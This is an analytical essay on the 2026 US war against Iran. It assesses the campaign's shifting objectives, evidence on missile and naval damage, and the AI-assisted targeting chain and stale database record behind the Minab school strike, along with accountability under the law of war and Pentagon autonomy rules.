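On the first day of the war, President Trump said he wanted to prevent Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon, destroy its missiles and raze its missile industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). Another Congressional Research Service briefing (2026) adds that he promised to annihilate Iran's navy and stop its allied militias from destabilising the region. Israel also attacked Iran's leaders, hoping to bring down the government.

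By the ceasefire, the official list of objectives was shorter. Caine said the president had set three military objectives: to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its defence industry. He left out the nuclear programme, the militias and the government. The shorter list was much easier to declare complete, but it does not necessarily conflict with the earlier one, because a president can have political aims that he does not assign to his air force.

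In July the United States aimed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and was open when the war began. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. war against Iran enters a new phase* (2026) reported that officials also hoped to bring Iran back to talks about its uranium. At the end of that month Trump considered bombing energy sites to make Iran accept American terms, according to Axios' *Trump considering strikes on Iranian energy targets within days* (2026). By November he was saying he did not need a deal.

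### Missiles and the navy

The fall in Iranian missile launches is the best evidence that the strikes worked. Heinrichs's *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* charts a steep drop in missile and drone launches by 3 March, and CENTCOM put the decline at more than 90 per cent by 25 March. Iran may have cut some launches by choice, to save missiles for a long war, but its crews were also struggling to bring out their launchers without being hit. American crews had failed to make launching that difficult for Iraq's Scud crews in 1991.

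The strikes did much less lasting damage to Iran's missile stock than officials claimed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 8 April that Iran's forces would be ineffective in combat for years. American intelligence undercut that claim within a month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In November, Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* reported an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. A former Pentagon official said that even 1,500 would be more than half the estimated pre-war stock.

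Israel National News' *Iran still has 1,700 ballistic missiles, produces 50 monthly* cites a Western assessment that Iran was building 50 missiles a month, about half the pre-war rate. At that rate, it could have made only about 350 in the seven months after the ceasefire. If it had 1,700 in November, about 1,350 or more had probably survived the bombing. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, warned that estimates like these can deserve extremely low confidence, partly because nobody outside Iran knew how many missiles it had originally.

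Iran's navy suffered heavier losses. CENTCOM counted more than 155 vessels damaged or destroyed, and the White House said that American forces had sunk every submarine and eliminated 97 per cent of Iran's naval mines. Iran can no longer send a fleet to sea, but it can still threaten merchant ships because small boats, mines and shore-based missiles are cheap, easy to hide and fairly quick to replace.

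### Uranium, the government and the strait

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Murphy (2026) reported in November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. Before the strikes that month, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Even if the strikes buried the uranium, inspectors would need to visit the sites to account for it.

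Iran's government survived. Israel killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first night, but his son Mojtaba, who is thought to be at least as hard-line, replaced him. By mid-March a human rights monitor had counted almost 1,800 people killed in Iran, most of them civilians, including children at the school in Minab.

On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that the White House called the strait's shipping lanes safe, while Iran's top security official said they would stay closed. Oil exports from the Gulf had rebounded, but at least 19 vessels were attacked between 1 and 27 November, and oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. The United States was relying on a naval blockade of Iran, which had turned back 163 vessels.

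The April ceasefire led to a memorandum in June, under which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade, according to Reuters' *Iran Peace Deal Looms, New Military Action Flares Near Hormuz Strait* (2026). The memorandum soon collapsed over who controlled the strait. Iran now insists on seven conditions, which suggest that its government does not think it has lost. It has not published the full list, but according to officials' statements collected in Asharq Al-Awsat's *بزشكيان يريد «حلاً سلمياً»... و«الحرس» يلوح بتوسيع الهجمات* (2026), the conditions include an end to sanctions and the blockade, compensation, and guarantees against further attacks.

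### Targets without a theory of victory

Two weeks into the war, the defence journalist Shashank Joshi argued in ChinaTalk's *Iran* that the allies had no theory of victory, meaning an account of how military action would produce the political result they wanted. The discussion considered how systems such as Maven can fill target banks on an industrial scale without such a theory. Software can rank a command post above a warehouse, but it cannot explain how destroying command posts would make a government give way.

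Joshi complained that officials announced the number of targets almost daily, as though going from 3,000 to 6,000 meant "twice the winning". He cited James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who had compared the tallies to body counts in Vietnam. Joshi wanted to know the strikes' effects, such as whether ships could pass freely, whether the government was losing control and whether Iran could still fire missiles in salvos.

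A target tally is in one respect a worse measure than the body count, because a struck target may be an empty building, while a dead soldier is at least a loss to the enemy. The comparison is less fair to the commanders' own assessments, which, as far as outsiders can see, also measured effects. When Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, announced the 10,000th target, he also said that Iran had lost 92 per cent of its largest naval vessels. CENTCOM tracked launch rates as well. Neither measure shows whether a tanker could get through the strait.

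Joshi gave the campaign clear credit for suppressing ballistic missiles. That success helps to explain his argument, because destroying launchers directly served the aim of stopping missile fire. The link between target and aim was less direct in the strait. The allies had thousands of targets ready on the first day, but Joshi pointed to how little the Americans had prepared for a threat to the strait, which was one of Iran's most predictable responses. The navy had removed its specialist minehunting ships from the region in January, and a former member of its Gulf fleet told him that the helicopters needed for a large clearance would take about a month to arrive.

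In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst Arquilla puts more blame on the air force. He thinks that it is obsessed with tempo and that it hopes AI will vindicate its old belief that bombing the enemy's homeland can win wars. His estimate that officers had just under three minutes for each target assumes a single reviewer working around the clock. His historical point is stronger, because finding targets faster does not remove the reasons earlier bombing campaigns failed to make governments surrender.

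### The case for the campaign

Caine argued in defence that the armed forces had achieved their objectives "as defined by the President". Cooper called the result a "generational military defeat" for Iran, in remarks reported by JNS (2026). The White House claimed that the strikes had destroyed more than 85 per cent of Iran's defence industry and grounded its air force. The first of these claims is hard to reconcile with missile production at half the old rate. But the Western official behind the November missile estimate agreed that the bombing had destroyed much of Iran's conventional military infrastructure.

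Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an analysis from August, defends air power more carefully. It separates the ends of a campaign from the ways and means of pursuing them. If the ends are unattainable or keep changing, air forces can do everything their commanders ask and still not bring victory. American military leaders had anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but politicians rejected the warning. The speed of the attack created an opening on the first night, but the allies had no operation ready to exploit the shock, and Iran recovered.

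The military also bears some of the blame, according to the analysis. Planners first chose targets to achieve identifiable effects but later drifted towards wearing down Iran's forces in general. The allies also killed Khamenei at the outset, which used up their greatest threat before any bargaining had begun and showed his successors that they were fighting for survival.

The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than 30 air campaigns and found that bombing coerces best when it convinces an enemy that his military plan cannot work. The July strikes on coastal radars, boats and anti-ship missiles followed this logic, so their targets were clearly connected to the aim of securing the strait. That connection was necessary but not enough. The strikes did not secure the strait, because Iran needs only to frighten shipping companies and insurers, and a few surviving missiles can do that.

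Politicians were responsible for the shifting aims, but American doctrine still required officers to notice when hitting the targets no longer served the objective. No public record shows whether they noticed and told the president.

### Whether the supply of targets kept the war going

A full target bank could have widened the war by leading planners to attack things they would otherwise have left alone. The best evidence for this comes from the last week before the ceasefire. On 3 April Politico reported that the Pentagon was running out of strategically important targets (Walker, 2026, *'Bridges next, then Electric Power Plants!' Trump threatens Iran's infrastructure*). One person it quoted expected the Americans to work through "a list of targets of ever decreasing significance" (Ukrainian News, *US running out of targets in Iran*). Politico then reported that planners were adding energy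 sites used by both civilians and the military, as the US looked for new objectives after five weeks of strikes (Iran International, 2026, *US expands potential Iran targets to more energy facilities*). This closely resembles planners adding targets to keep a force busy.

The order of events suggests another explanation, however. Trump had threatened bridges and power plants on the evening of 2 April, so the planners may have been finding targets to match his threat. Israel had approved its own updated list of energy targets in case negotiations failed, according to Iran International's *Israel prepares new Iran energy targets as Trump deadline looms* (2026). The ceasefire came a day after the report about the American list, so leaders stopped despite having a longer list. In May, Oman Observer's *As Trump weighs return to conflict in Iran* noted that some energy facilities were still untouched.

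The supply of targets could also have prolonged the war by making it easy to continue. On 11 March Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left to target". Officials were preparing at least two more weeks of strikes and said nobody had given an internal directive on when to stop. American forces then hit about 7,000 more targets.

In May Trump estimated that they had struck roughly 70 per cent of the list and could finish it in two weeks, according to Army Times' *Trump says war on Iran not ‘done’*. If the 13,000 targets struck were 70 per cent, the whole list held about 18,600, three times the number struck when he had earlier thought almost nothing was left. He may have been speaking loosely both times, but he was judging how much of the war remained by how much of the list remained, a habit that worries critics of target tallies. Planners were adding to the list even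 during the ceasefire. The EurAsian Times (2026) describes a new set of buried, mobile and dual-use targets that would be harder to find and destroy.

However, Trump's press secretary said after the ceasefire that he had always planned a campaign of four to six weeks, and it stopped after five and a half. Israel's defence minister, though, had said in March that the war had no time limit. The July bombing is better evidence of political control. It began after attacks on tankers, and American forces hit 80 targets on 7 July and 90 on 8 July, according to Task & Purpose. They could have hit several times as many. Trump also abandoned a plan to seize Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, because he feared heavy American casualties, and in late August he turned from reviving the June agreement to economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks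 despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Whether or not these decisions were sound, they concerned the war as a whole.

The Jerusalem Post reported that in August Trump considered a "fireworks" display against sites that American forces had already bombed, or similar ones, to give him a symbolic victory. The wish to strike came before the choice of targets, and almost any target would have done, which reverses the usual worry about target lists.

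The Pentagon has not published the internal records that could distinguish between these explanations. They would show when and why each target was nominated, what share of nominations validation boards rejected each week, and whether commanders scheduled aircraft before they had targets for them. A falling rejection rate in late March, with no change in the president's orders, would suggest that the list grew because planners needed targets. Minutes of the meetings with Trump, also unpublished, might show whether anyone recommended stopping and was told that thousands of targets remained.

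## How a school in Minab stayed on a target list

The Pentagon has kept its targeting records for Iran secret, but officials have described how one wrong entry reached the first day's target list. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the war was a few hours old and parents were hurrying to the school to take their children home.

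*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, published by the Los Angeles Times in September, gives the fullest account. Bloomberg reporters interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds. The officials blamed an accumulation of small decisions and missed opportunities rather than a single catastrophic choice.

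### How many people died

Nobody has produced a final count. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports the ambassador's figure below, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cites the Iranian authorities' figure. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives the state media and Amnesty International figures.

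| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, early March | No total | 150 students |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | No figure |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Some of the confusion comes from different uses of the number 168. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) follows state media in counting 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. But *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Gulf News) reports that state media gave 168 as the total number of dead, most of them children. It also reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd. That leaves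 156 for Minab, the same as Amnesty's total.

Almost all these figures may come from Iranian officials. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News in March that only sources close to the government had confirmed the toll, and that there were too few graves to match it. Human Rights Watch found some independent support by matching several names on the lists of victims with details on body bags and coffins. This is good evidence that many children died, but it doesn't verify the whole list. The best-supported estimate is roughly 156 dead, about 120 of them children. The United States has not published its own estimate.

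### What anyone could see from outside

The school had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful part of Iran's armed forces. The building was less than 100 yards from the Guards' naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, in which a dividing wall appears between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis suggests that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017.

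An image from 2018 shows the school with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Stewart and Ali found archived copies of the school's website. According to Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, CNN reported that people appeared to be playing in the yard in an image from December 2025.

Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM told Congress that the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. But walls had separated the school from the neighboring military base for about nine years, and the UN mission found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes.

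### A remark in the wrong system

Accounts of what happened inside the American military are much harder to check because they come from anonymous sources. These sources have direct knowledge, but some may also want to shift blame to another office.

By their account, American intelligence had classified the building years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a remark in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reported in June that the tool was not linked to the official database that planners use for targets. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst who thought the building looked like a school told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

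The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and is often updated by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency is replacing it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. Both are now in use, but the replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020 GAO found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. A Pentagon targeting manual revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

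MIDB also holds the no-strike lists. A planner checking whether the school was protected would therefore have consulted the same database that listed it as a naval facility. Staff had made a similar check before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but their databases contained the same mistake.

People who worked on targeting knew the problem well. In the mid-2010s some of the data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. From 2017 the agencies spent more than a year updating key information on several thousand targets in North Korea. General Jack Shanahan, who had overseen Project Maven, said he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017 because the profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

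The New York Times reported that targeting staff were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years, so it probably dated from about 2019. The walls and football pitch were already there by then, so the age of the imagery does not fully explain the error. If the images were as clear as the commercial ones, the staff could have seen evidence of the school. Someone who expects to see a naval facility may overlook signs such as a playground.

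### The rush before the first day

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's list. Talks with Iran had just collapsed, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express. Three people told CNN that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly.

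CENTCOM's staff could not update every record in time, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces. This order was sensible for protecting troops, but it left many fixed sites with information more than ten years old, even though strikes on fixed sites could most easily have waited.

Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. CNN's sources said senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The sources did not say how many records had a warning. If nearly all the records had one, it would not have made the school stand out, but it would have been a strong reason to doubt the whole list.

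The school's old label was still in the data entered into Maven, which recommended the school as a target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this in several minutes.

People still reviewed the target after that. Officials said confidence in the label stayed high at every stage, so each reviewer was probably checking how to attack a naval facility without checking whether it was one. CENTCOM vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began the formal vetting procedure, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip that step for the first day of a campaign.

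### The missing civilian-harm staff

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. The Biden administration responded by building up teams to study the risk to civilians before an attack, map where they lived and gathered, and look for less dangerous ways to strike. The programme began in 2022, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

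Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff working on this mission from about 200 people to fewer than 20, and CENTCOM's team fell from ten to one. Officials later refilled a few of the posts. No one on the team looked at the Minab site before the strike, partly because almost nobody was left and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. The rules did not require the team's review, although such reviews had become routine.

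Suppose the team had three 12-hour days to look at 1,000 targets. With ten people, it would have had about 22 minutes for each target, which is enough to study a recent satellite image and search a map for nearby schools. After the cut to one person, it would have had about two minutes.

### Which explanation fits best

The school would probably not have been on the list without the old record. People created the entry and failed to correct it, long before Maven reached CENTCOM. But the military knew that its records were often out of date, so the record alone does not explain why nobody caught the error in February 2026.

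Officials said that some of CENTCOM's staff relied on Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected the software to do this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

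After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had previously agreed to provide one.

The accounts given to Bloomberg and CNN are also hard to reconcile. If staff were waiting for software to warn them about old data, the databases already contained such warnings. Perhaps Maven did not display them, in which case the system's design was partly to blame. Or perhaps staff saw the warnings and commanders overruled them, in which case better software would have made little difference.

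The demand for so many targets so quickly best explains why known warnings had so little effect. The demand had a military purpose, because Iran might have hidden or fired its missiles if the opening attack had been smaller. But that argument applies much better to missile launchers than to a building that could not move. Commanders could have hit the launchers on the first day and held back strikes on buildings with doubtful records.

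The effect of the staff cuts is less certain. Current and former officials told Allam that the civilian-harm programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians hurt over the previous year. Some of these officials had worked on the programme, so they knew it well but also had a reason to defend it. Their claim was about American operations in general, and Bloomberg found it unclear whether the usual checks would have raised doubts about Minab. Still, looking for schools near military targets was the kind of work these specialists did.

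Early reports complicate all four explanations. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the area that officials might have confused with the school. The UN mission described intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Each account may describe part of the same file, or some may be wrong. The Pentagon's report could resolve these differences.

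### The UN finding and the American response

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, published its conclusions on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door.

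The mission considered the failure to verify the target worse than negligence. It said the United States had known there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. CNN's report of ignored warnings gives this some support. But someone could know that a record was old without knowing that there was a school at the site, and the published accounts do not establish that any commander who approved the strike had heard of the analyst's remark.

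The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense" and said only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had left the council over what it called anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric. Neither response addressed the evidence about the building. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reported that the mission had also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which makes it harder to dismiss its experts as allies of Tehran.

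President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that Trump was relying on an early intelligence assessment that the missile was Iranian, which analysts dismissed almost at once. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might be the cause, but said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Cooper has come closer to admitting American responsibility, by leaving Minab out of a denial. According to Airwars, when the New York Times documented damage to 39 Iranian schools and health facilities, he denied that American munitions had hit the other 38.

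### A finished report that nobody has released

On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. The general submitted a report in April, but CENTCOM kept it. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years and involving many layers of the system.

CENTCOM also left out a normal part of the battle damage assessment. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the available intelligence. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN reporter Cohen quotes a source who said the Pentagon was "in damage control". The official said the investigation was meant to replace the third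 stage because it needed to be independent of agencies that might have contributed to the error. The need for independence is a fair reason to keep the Defense Intelligence Agency from judging its own database, but it does not explain why only a handful of officers could read what witnesses had said. The lessons might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

In October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections were on 3 November, and the report was still unpublished in early December. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by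 continuing to describe the investigation as ongoing.

### The check most likely to have stopped the strike

The best chance to catch the error was probably the databases' warning about out-of-date records. Commanders could have kept every fixed site with such a record off the first day's list until someone had checked a recent image of it. In Minab, the image would have shown a walled-off building with its own entrance and a football pitch. This check would not have depended on the old label, and the missiles could still have hit the naval base next door.

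There was probably time for this. Fully updating 1,000 records in a few days would have been impossible, judging by the North Korean targets, which took more than a year, but a quick look is much less work. If 600 of the targets were fixed sites with old records and each look took 20 minutes, 20 analysts could have finished in one ten-hour day. Any sites they did not get to could have waited for the second day or the second week.

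Correcting the database in 2019 would have taken less work and removed the error at its source. But someone would have had to pass one analyst's remark between two unconnected systems, and someone would have had to act on it seven years before the building became a priority. A review by the civilian-harm team might have worked for the same reason as a fresh look at the image, although the team could only have advised commanders.

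A fresh look would more likely than not have saved the school, but this is far from certain. Several people reviewed the building after 2019 and did not change the label. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether they studied its surroundings or only confirmed that it was still standing. If they saw the playground and still accepted the label, one more reviewer might have done the same. An analyst would have been more likely to recognize the school if shown the picture without the label and asked to identify the building.

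## Who answers for a strike, and which rules require review

Officials who described the Minab inquiry blamed the strike on many small decisions by many people, which makes it hard to say who should answer for it. The law of war places duties on those who plan and approve attacks, but a criminal court can convict only a particular person who broke those duties with a guilty mind.

### What planners must do before an attack

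Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the main rules on precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state, and the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

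"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer who sees a missile crew about to fire may lawfully check less than one who plans to bomb a building next week. It is less clear whether a deadline that commanders set for themselves should count as a circumstance. If it does, a military could reduce its duty to check each target by demanding more targets.

In a 2025 article, the international lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo examined decision-support systems at each stage of the targeting cycle. They argued that the speed and scale of these systems can weaken human judgement well before anyone approves a strike. In their view, a lawyer assessing whether a military took precautions has to look at both the final decision and how analysts developed the target.

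### When a mistake becomes a crime

Suppose an officer approves the bombing of a clinic. If he knows it is a clinic, he intends to attack civilians. If he knows there is a substantial risk that it is a clinic and approves the strike anyway, he is reckless. If he does not know but should have found out, he is negligent.

The first case is a war crime and the third generally is not. Courts and scholars disagree about the second, recklessness. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that reckless attacks on civilians could be war crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers read as excluding recklessness. Bo argued in 2021 that whether a court could convict someone who used an unreliable autonomous weapon depends largely on this question. The question also matters for the Minab strike, where the UN mission accused the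 United States of recklessness. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over that strike, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that he knew, or should have known, his subordinates were committing. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so it does not apply if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake. He can still be guilty because of his own orders.

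Soldiers also use the phrase more loosely, to mean that a commander answers for whatever his unit does. In practice that usually means discipline, if anything. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

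A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty or soldiers exceeded their orders. If those forces broke the law, the state owes reparation. But no court can automatically hear such a claim, so payment often depends on diplomacy. The United States paid China $28 million for damage to its embassy and $4.5 million for the dead and injured, but a farm worker in Syria has no comparable means of pressing a claim.

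### Six people and one wrong building

Suppose a military database lists a building as an arms depot, but the army moved out five years ago and a clinic moved in. An aircraft bombs the building and kills 30 patients.

The database clerk had received a note about the move but had not entered it. She can point out that she had thousands of such notes, that her managers told her to deal with another country first, and that she did not know anyone planned to bomb the building.

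The analyst who nominated the depot used the official database, as the rules required. His superiors wanted 200 targets by Friday, and another office was responsible for keeping the records up to date.

The software company's program ranked the depot near the top of the list. The company can reply, as Palantir did after Minab, that it sold a tool for handling data and did not supply the data. The contract may not settle whether the company is responsible. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI project through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found the controls on data and human oversight scattered across supplementary documents, which left each project office to interpret them.

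Based on the facts in the file, the lawyer correctly advised that an arms depot is a lawful target and that the estimated civilian harm was within the limits. A lawyer's role is also only to advise. In Lawfare's *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, a former navy lawyer describes advising the officers who had the authority to order strikes. The article also notes that investigators of past strikes repeatedly found people filling gaps in their knowledge with assumptions. A lawyer has little chance of spotting those assumptions from a finished file.

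The approving officer had the lawyer's agreement and a complete folder, which did not mention a clinic. His legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available to him at the time.

The political leader ordered a large opening attack and never saw this target. He can say that he relied on the military to choose lawful targets.

Most of these excuses are partly true. The clerk knew about the move and the officer knew about the attack, but neither knew about both. A prosecutor who needs one person who knew both may not find one, although the organisation as a whole had the information.

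Senior commanders have the weakest excuses. They may not have known about the clinic, but if they knew that many records were years out of date, they knew that some targets were probably wrong. They also had the power to slow the process. The clerk had neither that power nor their overview of the records, though investigators would find her mistake easiest to identify.

### The responsibility gap

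Philosophers have a more radical worry that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He started from the ordinary idea that we are responsible for what a machine does only if we can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its designer nor its operator could have foreseen, so by that standard nobody may be responsible for the harm it does.

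Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could make its own choices. The commander did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

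The main reply is that a commander can be responsible for the risk he took even if he did not foresee the particular mistake. An officer who releases a weapon over a town without knowing how it will behave has made a choice that others can judge. Governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) holds that command, state and individual criminal responsibility still apply when a military uses AI. But it warns that bad data, operator error and poor oversight may together make responsibility much harder to establish.

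The law professor Kevin Jon Heller objected in 2023 that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human soldier, when real soldiers also kill civilians by mistake and rarely face prosecution. Bo's reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), disputes the contrast between humans and machines and discusses the accountability gaps that targeting mistakes leave. The record in Kunduz and Kabul supports Heller's point that such gaps can arise without AI, but that is a poor reason to accept more of them.

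Decision-support systems fit Sparrow's argument less well than autonomous weapons do, because a person approves each strike. But an officer who has 72 seconds and cannot see why the software recommended a target may also fail to meet Matthias's conditions for responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because he takes the blame for a system he had little control over. The commanders who decided how many targets he should review each hour come much closer to meeting the conditions, since they could have predicted that he would miss errors and could have given him more time.

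### The Pentagon's rules in December 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and later a co-author of the West Point experiment, told Breaking Defense (2023).

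Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained to Congress that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote. Some flexibility makes sense, because an anti-missile gun on a ship needs much less supervision than a drone over a city. But without a stated minimum, it is hard to show that anyone has broken the standard.

The directive does not clearly cover decision-support systems such as Maven. It mentions software that finds or ranks targets for an operator, but as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas Maven is a separate platform that can pass targets to many different weapons. The House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the directive to planning and target development. The defence analyst Bryan Clark, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting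 and Planning*, called this a "big change". Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, found that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says that the military follows the law and that people make the lethal decisions.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. According to a Small Wars Journal (2026) summary, the memorandum also holds commanders at every level personally accountable for its obligations. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating",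 partly because of lessons from Iran. He mentioned mine-hunting drones and space-based interceptors that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the update shortened testing or limited human judgement.

The deadline was 3 September. Two weeks later, journalists covering a congressional hearing still treated the 2023 text as the current rule, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since.

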